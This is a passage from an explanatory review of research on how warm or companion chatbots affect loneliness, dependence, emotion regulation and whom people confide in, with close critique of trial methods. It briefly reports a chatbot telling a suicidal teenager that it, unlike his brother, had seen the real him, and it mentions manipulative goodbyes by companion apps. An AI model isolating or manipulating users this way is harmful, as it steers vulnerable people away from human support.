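At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI or simply finish. Saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing, so the choice tested how they behaved as well as what they said. The 44% who said goodbye were much sadder about the conversations ending than those who didn't. But users of warm versions were not reliably more likely to say goodbye than users of cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version did too. Nearly 16% of those users felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for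 the other versions. Politeness may also explain some goodbyes, as it did in the companion app experiment.

None of this made people healthier or happier over the month. The emotional health score combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the social health score covered loneliness and contact with other people. Plausible values for the effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, a range that excludes an effect even a sixth as large as the one the Flourish trial found on positive affect. Because this result compares one chatbot with another, it shows only that adding warmth did nothing for emotional health. It doesn't show whether talking to a chatbot has an effect.

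People assigned to personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The personal-topics group also relied on the AI more, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. The AI's memory had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it.

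### How the researchers counted dependence

Averages can hide people who respond unusually, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the AI, and wanting by how sad they were that the week's conversations were over.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
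| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependence. To express the effect of warmth on this pattern, they used a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share with the pattern among users of warm versions − share among users of cold versions)

For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28 that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm version and 21% of those with a cold one showed it. The effect was larger when a warm version was combined with personal topics, the combination that most resembles a companion app. Compared with a cold version and policy debates, it produced one extra case for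 every 11 people.

The 23% figure alone is less alarming than it sounds. Liking fell in 41% of participants and wanting rose in 68%, so 28% would have shown both changes if the two had changed independently. Fewer did, because liking and wanting tended to move together. The classification also ignores the size of the changes, so someone whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by one counts the same as someone who was miserable without the chatbot.

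The difference between the groups is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to a version, but it is not overwhelming. The p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test, which checked only whether warmth increased the pattern. A standard two-sided test would roughly double it to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The result for warm versions with personal topics was much stronger (p = 0.002). "Harm" is also a strong word for a pattern of ratings among people whose well-being did not measurably suffer.

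A more basic limit is that the trial couldn't measure wanting by how much people used the AI, because participants talked to it on a fixed schedule for a fixed wage. The closest substitute is probably their stated intention to seek AI companionship in future, which the warm versions clearly raised.

### The comparison with a single session

Some of the most interesting claims rest on comparing people who had a month of conversations with people who had a single session. Kirk and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Someone who signs up for a month of daily chats may have more free time or more interest in AI than someone who signs up for one session. The researchers could adjust for starting questionnaire scores, but not for differences they hadn't measured. The month-long group also answered far more questions about their relationship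 with an AI, which might have encouraged them to think of it as a relationship.

The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that about 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. Attachment may grow with exposure, or the month-long study may have attracted people who bond more easily with software.

The same problem affects the question of whether personal conversations did harm. In the month-long study, people randomly assigned to discuss personal matters ended up slightly worse off than those assigned to debate policy. Either the personal conversations hurt or the debates helped, and the only way to tell is to compare both groups with the single-session group. That group's emotional health was about the same as the personal group's and slightly worse than the policy group's. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who talked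 about their feelings missed out on a benefit rather than suffering direct harm. That may well be right, but it relies on the comparison with the single-session group, which was not randomized.

The single-session study also assigned people to versions at random, so comparisons within it are sound. A month after their one conversation, people who had talked to a warm version were no keener on AI companionship than people who had talked to a cold one.

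### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The other month-long trial, run jointly by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, used ChatGPT itself. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 adults who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, to talk to a neutral, professional voice or to talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which means compulsive use with bad consequences.

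By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out that the holidays or the season caused both changes.

People randomly assigned to type spent 4.4 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.6 for those assigned the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive one. The effects on well-being are harder to interpret than this difference in time. In the March 2025 version of the paper, voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but only after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long each person used ChatGPT.

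That adjustment can undo the benefit of randomising. Suppose one person types to ChatGPT for six minutes a day and another talks to the expressive voice for six minutes. That is typical use for the voice group but unusually heavy use for the typing group, so the person typing may have been lonelier to begin with. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore tends to make typing look worse, as it did in the results. The differences were also small, so they are a poor basis for choosing between voice and text.

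Dropout is another concern. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial recruited 2,539 people, so fewer than two in five finished it. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end.

The two trials also got different results for personal conversations, but they compared personal topics with different things and asked different questions. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence with personal topics than with a free choice of topic, again after adjusting for time, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that personal topics increased reliance. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance partly by asking whether people had acted on the AI's advice, which is easier after a chat about a job than after a debate about policy.

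### Why heavy users fare worse

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, less social and more dependent on it. This was the trial's most widely shared finding, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond their five minutes.

Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, which solves part of the problem but can't remove the effect of events during the month. Suppose the employee with the failed project joins such a trial, and her closest friend moves abroad in the second week. She sees fewer people, feels lonelier and spends her evenings talking to ChatGPT. The data would show heavy use alongside worsening loneliness even if the chatbot had not affected her, or had helped a little.

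Phang and colleagues found signs that people's circumstances influence how much they use ChatGPT. Participants who socialised less at the start tended to use it more, though the link was weak (correlation −0.09). The link between use and a later fall in socialising was stronger (−0.22), but it accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people.

Their analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use shows how such patterns can mislead. They ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. In an early sample, most of these cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned voice or text at random, voice users did not clearly show more of these cues. The earlier difference apparently arose because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose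 voice, rather than because voice made conversations more emotional.

Emotional use was also concentrated in a small number of users. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, and even among them, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers that detect emotional cues. A small number showed such cues in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional cues stayed level or declined for most users and increased for a small group.

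We can learn little about that small group from a trial in which the average person chats for five minutes a day. People who already use companion chatbots may also react differently. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 such users talked to a generic chatbot once a week, and by the third week they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. Fang and colleagues likewise found more dependence on ChatGPT among people who had used companion chatbots before.

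Loneliness and chatbot use probably increase each other to some extent. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions. Whichever is the cause, it is reasonable to check on someone whose use rises sharply.

### Relief from loneliness

Short-term results are more favourable. In experiments summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief was temporary, though a week-long study also found it, and it seems to come from feeling heard. Julian De Freitas led both this research and the audit of manipulative goodbyes, so the research can't be dismissed as the work of people who see no problem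 with companion apps.

A human may still relieve loneliness better than a chatbot. In another study described in the same article, people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely than people who texted a chatbot. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

These results are consistent with the month-long trials. In the loop equation, a push can lift someone's mood every evening without changing their usual level, and the end-of-month questionnaires measured something closer to that usual level. An hour of feeling heard still has some value for someone alone late at night, provided the chatbot doesn't replace help that would last longer.

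### Whether it counts as addiction

A common model of behavioural addiction has six components: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, alters their mood, must increase to have the same effect, causes withdrawal when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and pulls the person back after they quit. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes how Karen Shen and her colleagues looked for these components in 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Some were absorbed in role play and fantasy worlds, some treated the chatbot as a close friend or partner, and others couldn't stop looking things up. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports similar accounts from teenagers who found it hard to give up Character.AI.

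Posts like these show what the problem feels like to people who think they have it, but not how common it is. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics see too little evidence that people's lives suffer, but they also warn against leaving real problems undiagnosed.

Withdrawal is the component of addiction with the most vivid evidence. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role play, users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this reaction to withdrawal, but concedes that clinicians might not be able to diagnose it. People also grieve when a friend moves away or a partner suddenly turns cold, without being considered addicted. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* leaves open whether trouble adapting to the loss of an AI companion is anything more than an understandable reaction.

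The questionnaires also draw such distinctions poorly. Many use items from research on social media or smartphones, and according to the scoping review of mental health harms, some may fail to separate emotional dependence from practical dependence. Someone who panics when ChatGPT goes down on the day of a deadline could score highly without feeling any bond with it.

Even "attachment" may be too strong a word. *Human-AI attachment* sets out the classic theory, in which an attachment figure comforts a person in distress and gives them the confidence to explore. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at parting, feeling understood, reliance and willingness to confide, but not whether the AI gave people that confidence. Attachment is also not necessarily bad. Harvard reports that De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment to an AI from the dysfunctional kind.

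*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, finds that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. That seems right. Kirk and colleagues' trial, which is stronger evidence than any collection of posts, supports the more modest claim that a month of conversations with a warm chatbot leaves people wanting more AI companionship without improving their emotional or social health. This is consistent with mild dependence, but to show addiction, researchers would have to follow people who can use a chatbot as much as they like and see whether some keep using it even as their work, health or relationships deteriorate.

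### Severe harm to vulnerable people

Neither trial could reveal much about rare, severe harm. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, and people pressed it only for technical problems. But even if something happens to none of 2,000 people in a month, its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 670, and a far lower rate would still affect many people on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Most of what is known about severe cases therefore comes from outside trials. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over the suicide of a teenager who had turned to ChatGPT for advice about ending his life. A lawsuit presents one side's allegations, and although records of the conversations can show how the chatbot replied, they can't by themselves establish whether he would have lived without it. Treuer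 and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, write that intensive use may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Their viewpoint is based on emerging clinical observations, which can identify a danger but can't show how common it is. Illness could also lead to heavier chatbot use, since someone who is becoming unwell may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* reports a proposal that clinicians ask patients with disturbed mental states about problematic chatbot use. Asking takes little time, and the answer is useful whether the chatbot use is a cause or a symptom.

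## Effects on people's own skills and on turning to others

People may get worse at handling their feelings if a system does it for them, and they may turn to friends and family less often. These changes are slow, so a month of mood questionnaires could miss them. Either one could leave someone worse off after years of use, even if every conversation helped at the time.

The evidence on people's skill at managing their own emotions comes mostly from small children whose parents calm them with screens, which is only an analogy to AI systems that manage emotions. Research on whether people still turn to others for support does involve AI chatbot users, but none of those chatbots managed feelings continuously.

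### How children learn to calm themselves

Babies can do little to calm themselves, so adults calm them. *Cure for tantrums?* (Konok, Binet and colleagues, 2024) describes emotion regulation as a process that starts outside the child and gradually moves inside. A parent picks up a furious toddler, tells him he is angry because his tower fell down, and stays with him until the anger passes. After hundreds of such episodes, the child can do some of this himself.

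In Children and Screens' *The Costs of Using Devices to Calm Children*, the child development researcher Peter Reschke compares a child's moments of distress to lessons taught by the parent. A child who gets a phone whenever he is upset will often calm down, but he misses the lesson. Radesky, who has studied the practice over time, makes a similar point in Michigan Medicine's *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire*, saying that a device distracts children from a feeling without teaching them a skill.

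In terms of the loop equation, a parent's help brings the child's mood back up and, over the years, also lowers f, so the child recovers faster alone. A phone may only bring the mood back up. But distraction does reduce strong emotion in young children, and Reschke points out that the lesson can come after the child has calmed down. The concern is therefore about children for whom a phone regularly replaces an adult's help, not about occasional use during a tantrum.

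### Children calmed with screens

Konok and colleagues followed 265 families in Nova Scotia, Canada. Parents filled in questionnaires in 2020, when their children were about three and a half, and again a year later. They reported how often they let their child use media to calm down when upset, and 38% said they did this regularly or frequently. They also rated the child's anger, impulsivity and effortful control, the ability to concentrate and hold back a first impulse.

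The table compares children whose parents regularly calmed them with screens with children whose parents rarely or never did.

| A year later, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Difference in points | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.30 | +0.26 |
| Effortful control | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Impulsivity | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.07 |

These differences are adjusted for each child's score at the start, total screen time, the parent's stress and the family's income and education. The paper's standardised coefficients, 0.128 for anger and −0.108 for effortful control, look smaller because they measure the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in screen-calming, not the difference between the two groups.

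The main doubt is whether the anger or the use of screens to calm children came first, since parents have more reason to hand a tablet to an angry child. In this study, angrier children did tend to be calmed with screens more often a year later. This estimate (0.159) was at least as large as the one for the opposite direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding.

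Adjusting for anger at the start only partly solves this problem, because a short questionnaire measures temper imperfectly. Suppose two children get the same anger score in 2020, but one is much harder to soothe. His parents use the tablet more, and his temper shows up more clearly the following year. It would then look as if the tablet had made him angrier.

The same parent also answered all the questions about a child, and the study began during a pandemic lockdown. Of the families who dropped out, 52% had regularly used screens to calm their child, so the study lost many of the children who were most important to follow.

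Daily diaries show the order of events more clearly. *Temporal Associations Between Parents' Daily Reports of Media Motivations, Infant Affect* used 21 days of diaries from 401 parents of one-year-olds. When a child was fussier than usual, parents used more media that day to calm or occupy the child, and more to occupy the child the next day. Media use did not predict a fussier child the next day. When parents used more media than usual to calm a child, they reported more comforting the next day, which suggests that screens weren't replacing comfort in the short term. But three weeks of diaries can't show whether a skill fails to develop over a year.

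Longer studies have had conflicting results. *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years*, a scoping review, describes one by Radesky and colleagues that found links in both directions, specifically in boys and in children with very active, outgoing temperaments. Another, by Gueron-Sela and colleagues, found no link between screen-calming during lockdown and later behaviour problems. Konok and colleagues cite a third study, in which screen-calming preceded more negative emotion only in children who had shown little at first.

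Reschke's team followed hundreds of families for five years. Children whose parents relied more on screens to calm them at age two were more likely to show signs of problematic media use at seven, such as anxiety when they couldn't use a device. Problematic media use isn't the same as poor emotion regulation. Anxious and less educated parents also relied on screens more at the start, so other differences between families may explain some of the link. BYU's *Media use regulation* calls the long-term effects mixed, because some children whose parents calmed them with media showed more empathy.

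The diaries are fairly good evidence that upset children get more screen time. It is less certain that screen time then slows their learning, and the average effect, if there is one, is probably small.

### Whether adults lose the skill

Adults have already learned to calm themselves, so the risk for them is getting out of practice. None of the chatbot trials described so far tested how well adults handled bad feelings without the chatbot, before and after months of use. Someone could score well on the trials' questionnaires about well-being and loneliness while relying on an AI system to manage much of their distress.

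The loop equation shows why such a loss would be easy to miss. Suppose bad news lowers the employee's mood by 20 points, and a system with k = 0.3 pushes her back towards her usual level. Her own f is 0.5 at first and rises to 0.6 after a year of relying on the system.

| Points below her usual level two hours later | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| With the system | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Without the system | 5.0 | 7.2 |

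After a year, she still recovers much better with the system on than she did alone at the start (1.8 points below her usual level, compared with 5), so neither she nor the company would have much reason to worry. The loss becomes obvious only when the system is off. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether f rises like this in real users.

A tablet playing cartoons is also a poor comparison for some AI systems. A chatbot that helps the employee name her dread and think of another way to see the meeting does part of what a parent does, and she might learn from it. Adults can keep a skill that a machine helped them practise, though the students trained with heart-rate feedback were shown to keep theirs for only a few minutes. A room that dims its lights when her pulse rises is more like the tablet, because she doesn't have to do or notice anything.

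*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers tentative evidence from 114 conversations between 110 adults and companion chatbots on Character.AI or Replika, excluding pure role play. The researchers define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's independence. They found at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, in 63% of the conversations but only 10% of users' messages. Signs of actual harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. Some users also showed less confidence in their own judgment.

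These transcripts can't show that anyone lost a skill. Of the 63 people in the wider dataset whose records included usable times, half had chat histories covering less than about two and a half hours. People who doubt their own judgment may also be more likely to ask a chatbot what to do.

### What sharing a feeling does for a relationship

Telling a friend about a bad day can make someone feel better and also strengthen the friendship. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people form, deepen and maintain relationships partly by sharing emotions and asking for support. If the employee tells a friend that she is dreading Thursday, he learns that she trusts him. He can ask on Friday how it went, and he may later bring her his own troubles. She gets practice at asking for help and, when he confides in her, at giving it.

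A chatbot may calm someone as well as a friend would, but the friend won't know that anything was wrong. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when someone confides in an AI instead, the people around them lose chances for support and shared experience. A study that measures only the user's well-being would miss this loss.

Shi and colleagues argue that people often start confiding in an AI unintentionally, while doing something else. An employee asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry she is with a colleague, and gets a kind reply. The next time she is upset, she may go to the chatbot first. This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier choices make similar choices more likely later.

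Convenience probably strengthens the habit of turning to a chatbot, because friends are sometimes asleep, busy or in a bad mood. A chatbot can also discourage its user from confiding in other people. Shi and colleagues quote Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything itself. This single extreme case doesn't show how often chatbots discourage users from confiding in others.

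### Choosing between a person and an AI

In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), volunteers recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to talk about it with an AI or with a stranger who was also taking part. Between 63% and 75% chose the AI, depending on the experiment. They expected a human to be slightly more supportive but much more judgmental.

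In two of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned people to an AI or a human partner, regardless of which they had chosen, and told them which it was. Each pair chatted by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The AI and the human listeners got the same instruction to be supportive. The final analysis covered 944 people.

People who had chosen an AI and got one rated the conversation as more empathic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human did. People who had wanted a human but got an AI rated the conversation no better than people who talked to a human did, except on satisfaction, which was higher with the AI when the researchers combined the two experiments. An automatic rating found the same level of empathy in the AI's replies to both groups, so the difference seems to come from how people received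 the replies.

This finding doesn't show that letting people choose makes AI support work better, because the researchers randomised the partner but not the choice, and people who choose an AI may simply like talking to one. It does limit the common claim that AI gives better emotional support than humans. In these short chats, that was largely true only for people who already preferred AI, and the human was a stranger rather than a close friend.

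Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. Each group's figures from before the conversation suggest a more hopeful interpretation.

| Share choosing AI | Before the conversation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
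| People who talked to an AI | 68% | 70% |
| People who talked to a human | 62% | 46% |

Most of the gap arose because people who talked to a human shifted their preference towards humans. The comparison is rough, since the question afterwards was about a future experience and specified a human stranger. A likely reason for the shift is that people found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected, which someone who always picks the AI has no chance to discover.

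The AI conversations also changed people's expectations. Participants found the AI more supportive than they had expected, whether they had wanted to talk to an AI or a human. Those who had wanted a human afterward rated the AI's support as highly as those who chose AI had rated it beforehand.

### Preferences after a month of conversations

Shi and colleagues also used the 28-day ChatGPT trial to test whether preferences shift over a longer period. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a human, and they could say yes to both.

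| Assigned conversations | Would choose a human | Would choose an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% → 72.3% | 31.6% → 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 80.5% → 75.1% | 24.9% → 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% → 81.6% | 20.2% → 19.0% |

After a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for humans had fallen by 10.3 percentage points and preference for AI had risen by 11.6. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics, so using ChatGPT doesn't seem to explain the shift by itself. Among people who could discuss anything, the condition closest to ordinary use, preference for AI rose significantly more than in the non-personal group, but preference for humans did not fall significantly more.

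Random assignment makes this the best evidence that talking to an AI about personal matters changes whom people want to talk to. But at the start, 32% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20% of the non-personal group, which is a wide gap for groups formed at random. The trial's heavy dropout may also have affected the result if people who disliked confiding in an AI were more likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for preferences at the start, which helps but can't recover the missing answers of people who left.

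These are also stated preferences. Nobody recorded whom participants turned to when something went wrong, and most of the personal group would still have chosen a human. In the same trial, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on how much people socialised. People's preferences about whom to confide in may change before their habits do, or without their habits changing at all.

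People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed affection or empathy were more likely to prefer an AI at the end. The chatbot's expressions of empathy were the strongest predictor of not choosing a human. But people who confide more also get more sympathetic replies, so the replies may not have caused the shift in preference.

A smaller randomised study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), found that using a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships over 21 days. However, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. With 183 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and harm to friendships might take longer than three weeks to appear.

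### Character.AI users over a year

Studies of people who already use companion chatbots can show what happens over longer periods, but these people, like the heavy ChatGPT users, chose how much to use the chatbots. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. The work has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

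Users with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to say they used chatbots mainly for company. Users who said this had lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbot intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, so what people use a chatbot for may matter more than how much time they spend with it. Using chatbots for company did not appear to weaken the link between having few close contacts and lower well-being.

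This survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the unhappiness or the companionship use came first.

*Living with AI Companions*, by many of the same researchers, did follow users over time, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and then 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for company and confide in them more a year later. This resembles the path dependence in Shi and colleagues' experiments, except that people here reported what they did rather than what they would choose.

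How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers allowed for their earlier well-being and current use. Zhang and colleagues instead found small indirect links. One ran through contact with other people, and they estimated it by multiplying two coefficients:

indirect link = (use → time with people) × (time with people → well-being)

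For intensity of use, this is about −0.17 × 0.14, or −0.02. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this route. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

Even that small figure may not reflect an effect of chatbots. Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with other people only in the follow-up survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being. The results are consistent with chatbots displacing human contact, but all three were measured at once, so the study can't show that the chatbot use came first.

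The study also lost 63% of its original sample, which adds more doubt. Most of those who dropped out had left the survey platform, which may have had nothing to do with chatbots. But the people who returned had lower well-being and lighter use at the start than those who didn't. The study underestimates harm if the heavy users who dropped out had become isolated, and overestimates it if they left because they were busy with new friends. The researchers applied a statistical correction using data from the start of the study, but it can't recover what happened to the missing people during the year.

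Everyone in the original sample had used Character.AI for more than a month. The 108 who had quit by the follow-up did so by choice, so they can't be treated as equivalent to people who never started.

### Loneliness and chatbot use

In a broader study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, including people who didn't use chatbots for company. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that participants answered up to four surveys and that 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially at any one time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

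The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness.

| Measure | Loneliness predicted more chatbot use later | Chatbot use predicted more loneliness later |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No |

Both measures suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only the single question suggests that chatbots then make them lonelier. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feeling isolated can change within a few months, whereas a person's general sense of connection changes more slowly and may need more time to show an effect. That is plausible, but a bad week can also more easily affect the answer to a single question, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

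A breakup or a move could also explain the result by making someone lonelier and leading them to use a chatbot, so the surveys included questions about major life events. These events did not predict more social chatbot use later. The questions would not have captured smaller changes, such as a friend who gradually stops calling.

Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four. People whose loneliness was rapidly worsening or who had just found a partner might well have stopped filling in surveys.

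## When unpleasant feelings are useful

A system that manages feelings could do harm even when it works, because some unpleasant feelings are useful, such as the worry that makes an employee check her figures. If a system removes someone's anger at unfair treatment, the treatment may continue.

Most of the evidence that unpleasant feelings can be useful comes from people who regulated their own feelings, so it applies to AI only by analogy. The experiments on conflicts between people did use AI chatbots, but nobody appears to have tested the claim on a system that manages feelings continuously.

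### What anger, guilt and fear do

Unpleasant feelings tend to push people to deal with whatever caused them. Angry people resist unfair treatment, guilty people try to make up for what they did wrong, and frightened people take precautions. People also seek out these feelings when they expect to need them. In one study, volunteers chose angry music before playing a fighting game.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people who reappraised the situation accepted more unfair offers, presumably because they felt less outrage. In a related experiment, people who reappraised while making the offers made more unfair ones, because they felt less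 guilty. Accepting $2 out of $10 is reasonable in a single game, since the alternative is nothing. It does more harm when two people deal with each other every week and one learns that the other will accept unfair offers.

Fear of illness seems to involve a similar trade-off. *Coping With Health Threats* (Smith, Willroth and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,241 Americans for three months of the Covid pandemic. Those who reappraised more were less afraid of the virus and had better mental health, but they followed fewer of the recommended precautions. People who used reappraisal to feel warmer towards others, rather than less afraid, also had better mental health, but they did not follow fewer precautions. These are correlations, but they suggest that adding a pleasant feeling may be safer than removing a useful fear.

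### Stress that a person can change

Reappraisal leaves the situation as it is, so it should help most when nothing can be done to change it. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013), in *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, tested this with 170 people. They measured how good each person was at reappraisal, how severe and controllable their recent stress was, and how depressed they were. People who were better at reappraisal were less depressed if their stress was uncontrollable, but more depressed if they could have changed its source.

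Someone who is good at seeing the bright side of a bad job may stay in it too long. But the study can't show that reappraisal caused the depression. People may also become good at reappraisal because a problem they could have solved has dragged on for months.

Research in daily life partly supports this idea, since people who reappraise more when they have less control tend to report higher well-being. But people don't reliably do this on their own. In *Moment-to-Moment Interplay Among Stress Appraisals and Emotion Regulation Flexibility in Daily Life*, people under mild stress reappraised more when they felt more in control, the opposite of what would be best according to the theory. Under intense stress, their sense of control made no difference to how much they reappraised. A system that learned from users' usual behavior would copy this mismatch.

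Troy suggests that people facing stress they can change should solve the problem or seek support from others (Association for Psychological Science, *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*). Shu (2021) tested a related idea about how people help others, which is closer to what a chatbot does. Some participants wrote about a personal event that made them anxious or sad, and strangers wrote back to help. Anxiety usually concerns something that might still be prevented, while sadness follows a loss that can't be undone. As Shu predicted, advice suited anxious people better and emotional support suited sad people better. A second study compared changing the situation with reappraising it, and found the expected pattern only after adjusting for differences between individuals.

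### Calming down about politics

Ford and Feinberg's group studied 1,552 people who voted for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 US election, which she lost to Donald Trump. The table shows how strongly reappraisal predicted political action such as protesting, donating or volunteering. A value of −1 would mean that people who reappraised more always took less action, and 0 would mean no link.

| Participants | Political action | Link with reappraisal |
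|---|---|---|
| 140 students, November 2016 | Taken since the election | −0.27 |
| 222 online workers, about three weeks after the election | Planned up to the inauguration | −0.15 |
| 145 of the same workers, January 2017 | Taken since the first survey | −0.09 (not significant) |
| 285 online workers, March 2017 | Planned for the rest of 2017 | −0.28 |
| 305 online workers, March 2017 | Planned for the rest of 2017 | −0.22 |
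| 305 online workers, June 2017 | Planned for the rest of 2017 | −0.19 |
| 295 online workers, June 2017 | Planned for the rest of 2017 | −0.13 |

The pattern is consistent, but it may arise because people who care less about politics find it easier both to calm down and to take no political action. Experiments with the two June samples could test this. Ford and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to reappraise a news film about Trump's first 100 days, for instance by thinking that in 20 years it would seem a blip, and told the others to let themselves feel whatever they felt.

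Reappraisal lowered unpleasant emotion by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, but it did not lower intended political action in either. People who reappraised planned slightly more action, by 0.12 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.03 in the second, though neither difference was significant.

The paper's abstract nevertheless reports experimental evidence of a downside, based on an indirect effect calculated by multiplying two links, as in the Character.AI study. In the first experiment, the instruction changed unpleasant emotion by about −0.3, and that emotion's link with intended action was about 0.3, which gives an indirect effect of −0.09. The total effect on intended action was +0.12, so something else about the instruction must have raised it by about 0.21. Ford and colleagues suggest that being told to calm down made some people want to assert their independence.

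A simpler explanation is that the link between emotion and action isn't causal. The experiments randomised the instruction people received but not the emotion they felt, and people who care more about politics probably get angrier and also act more. If so, calming them wouldn't change how much they care. However, adjusting for political identity weakened the average link between reappraisal and action only slightly, from −0.21 to −0.16.

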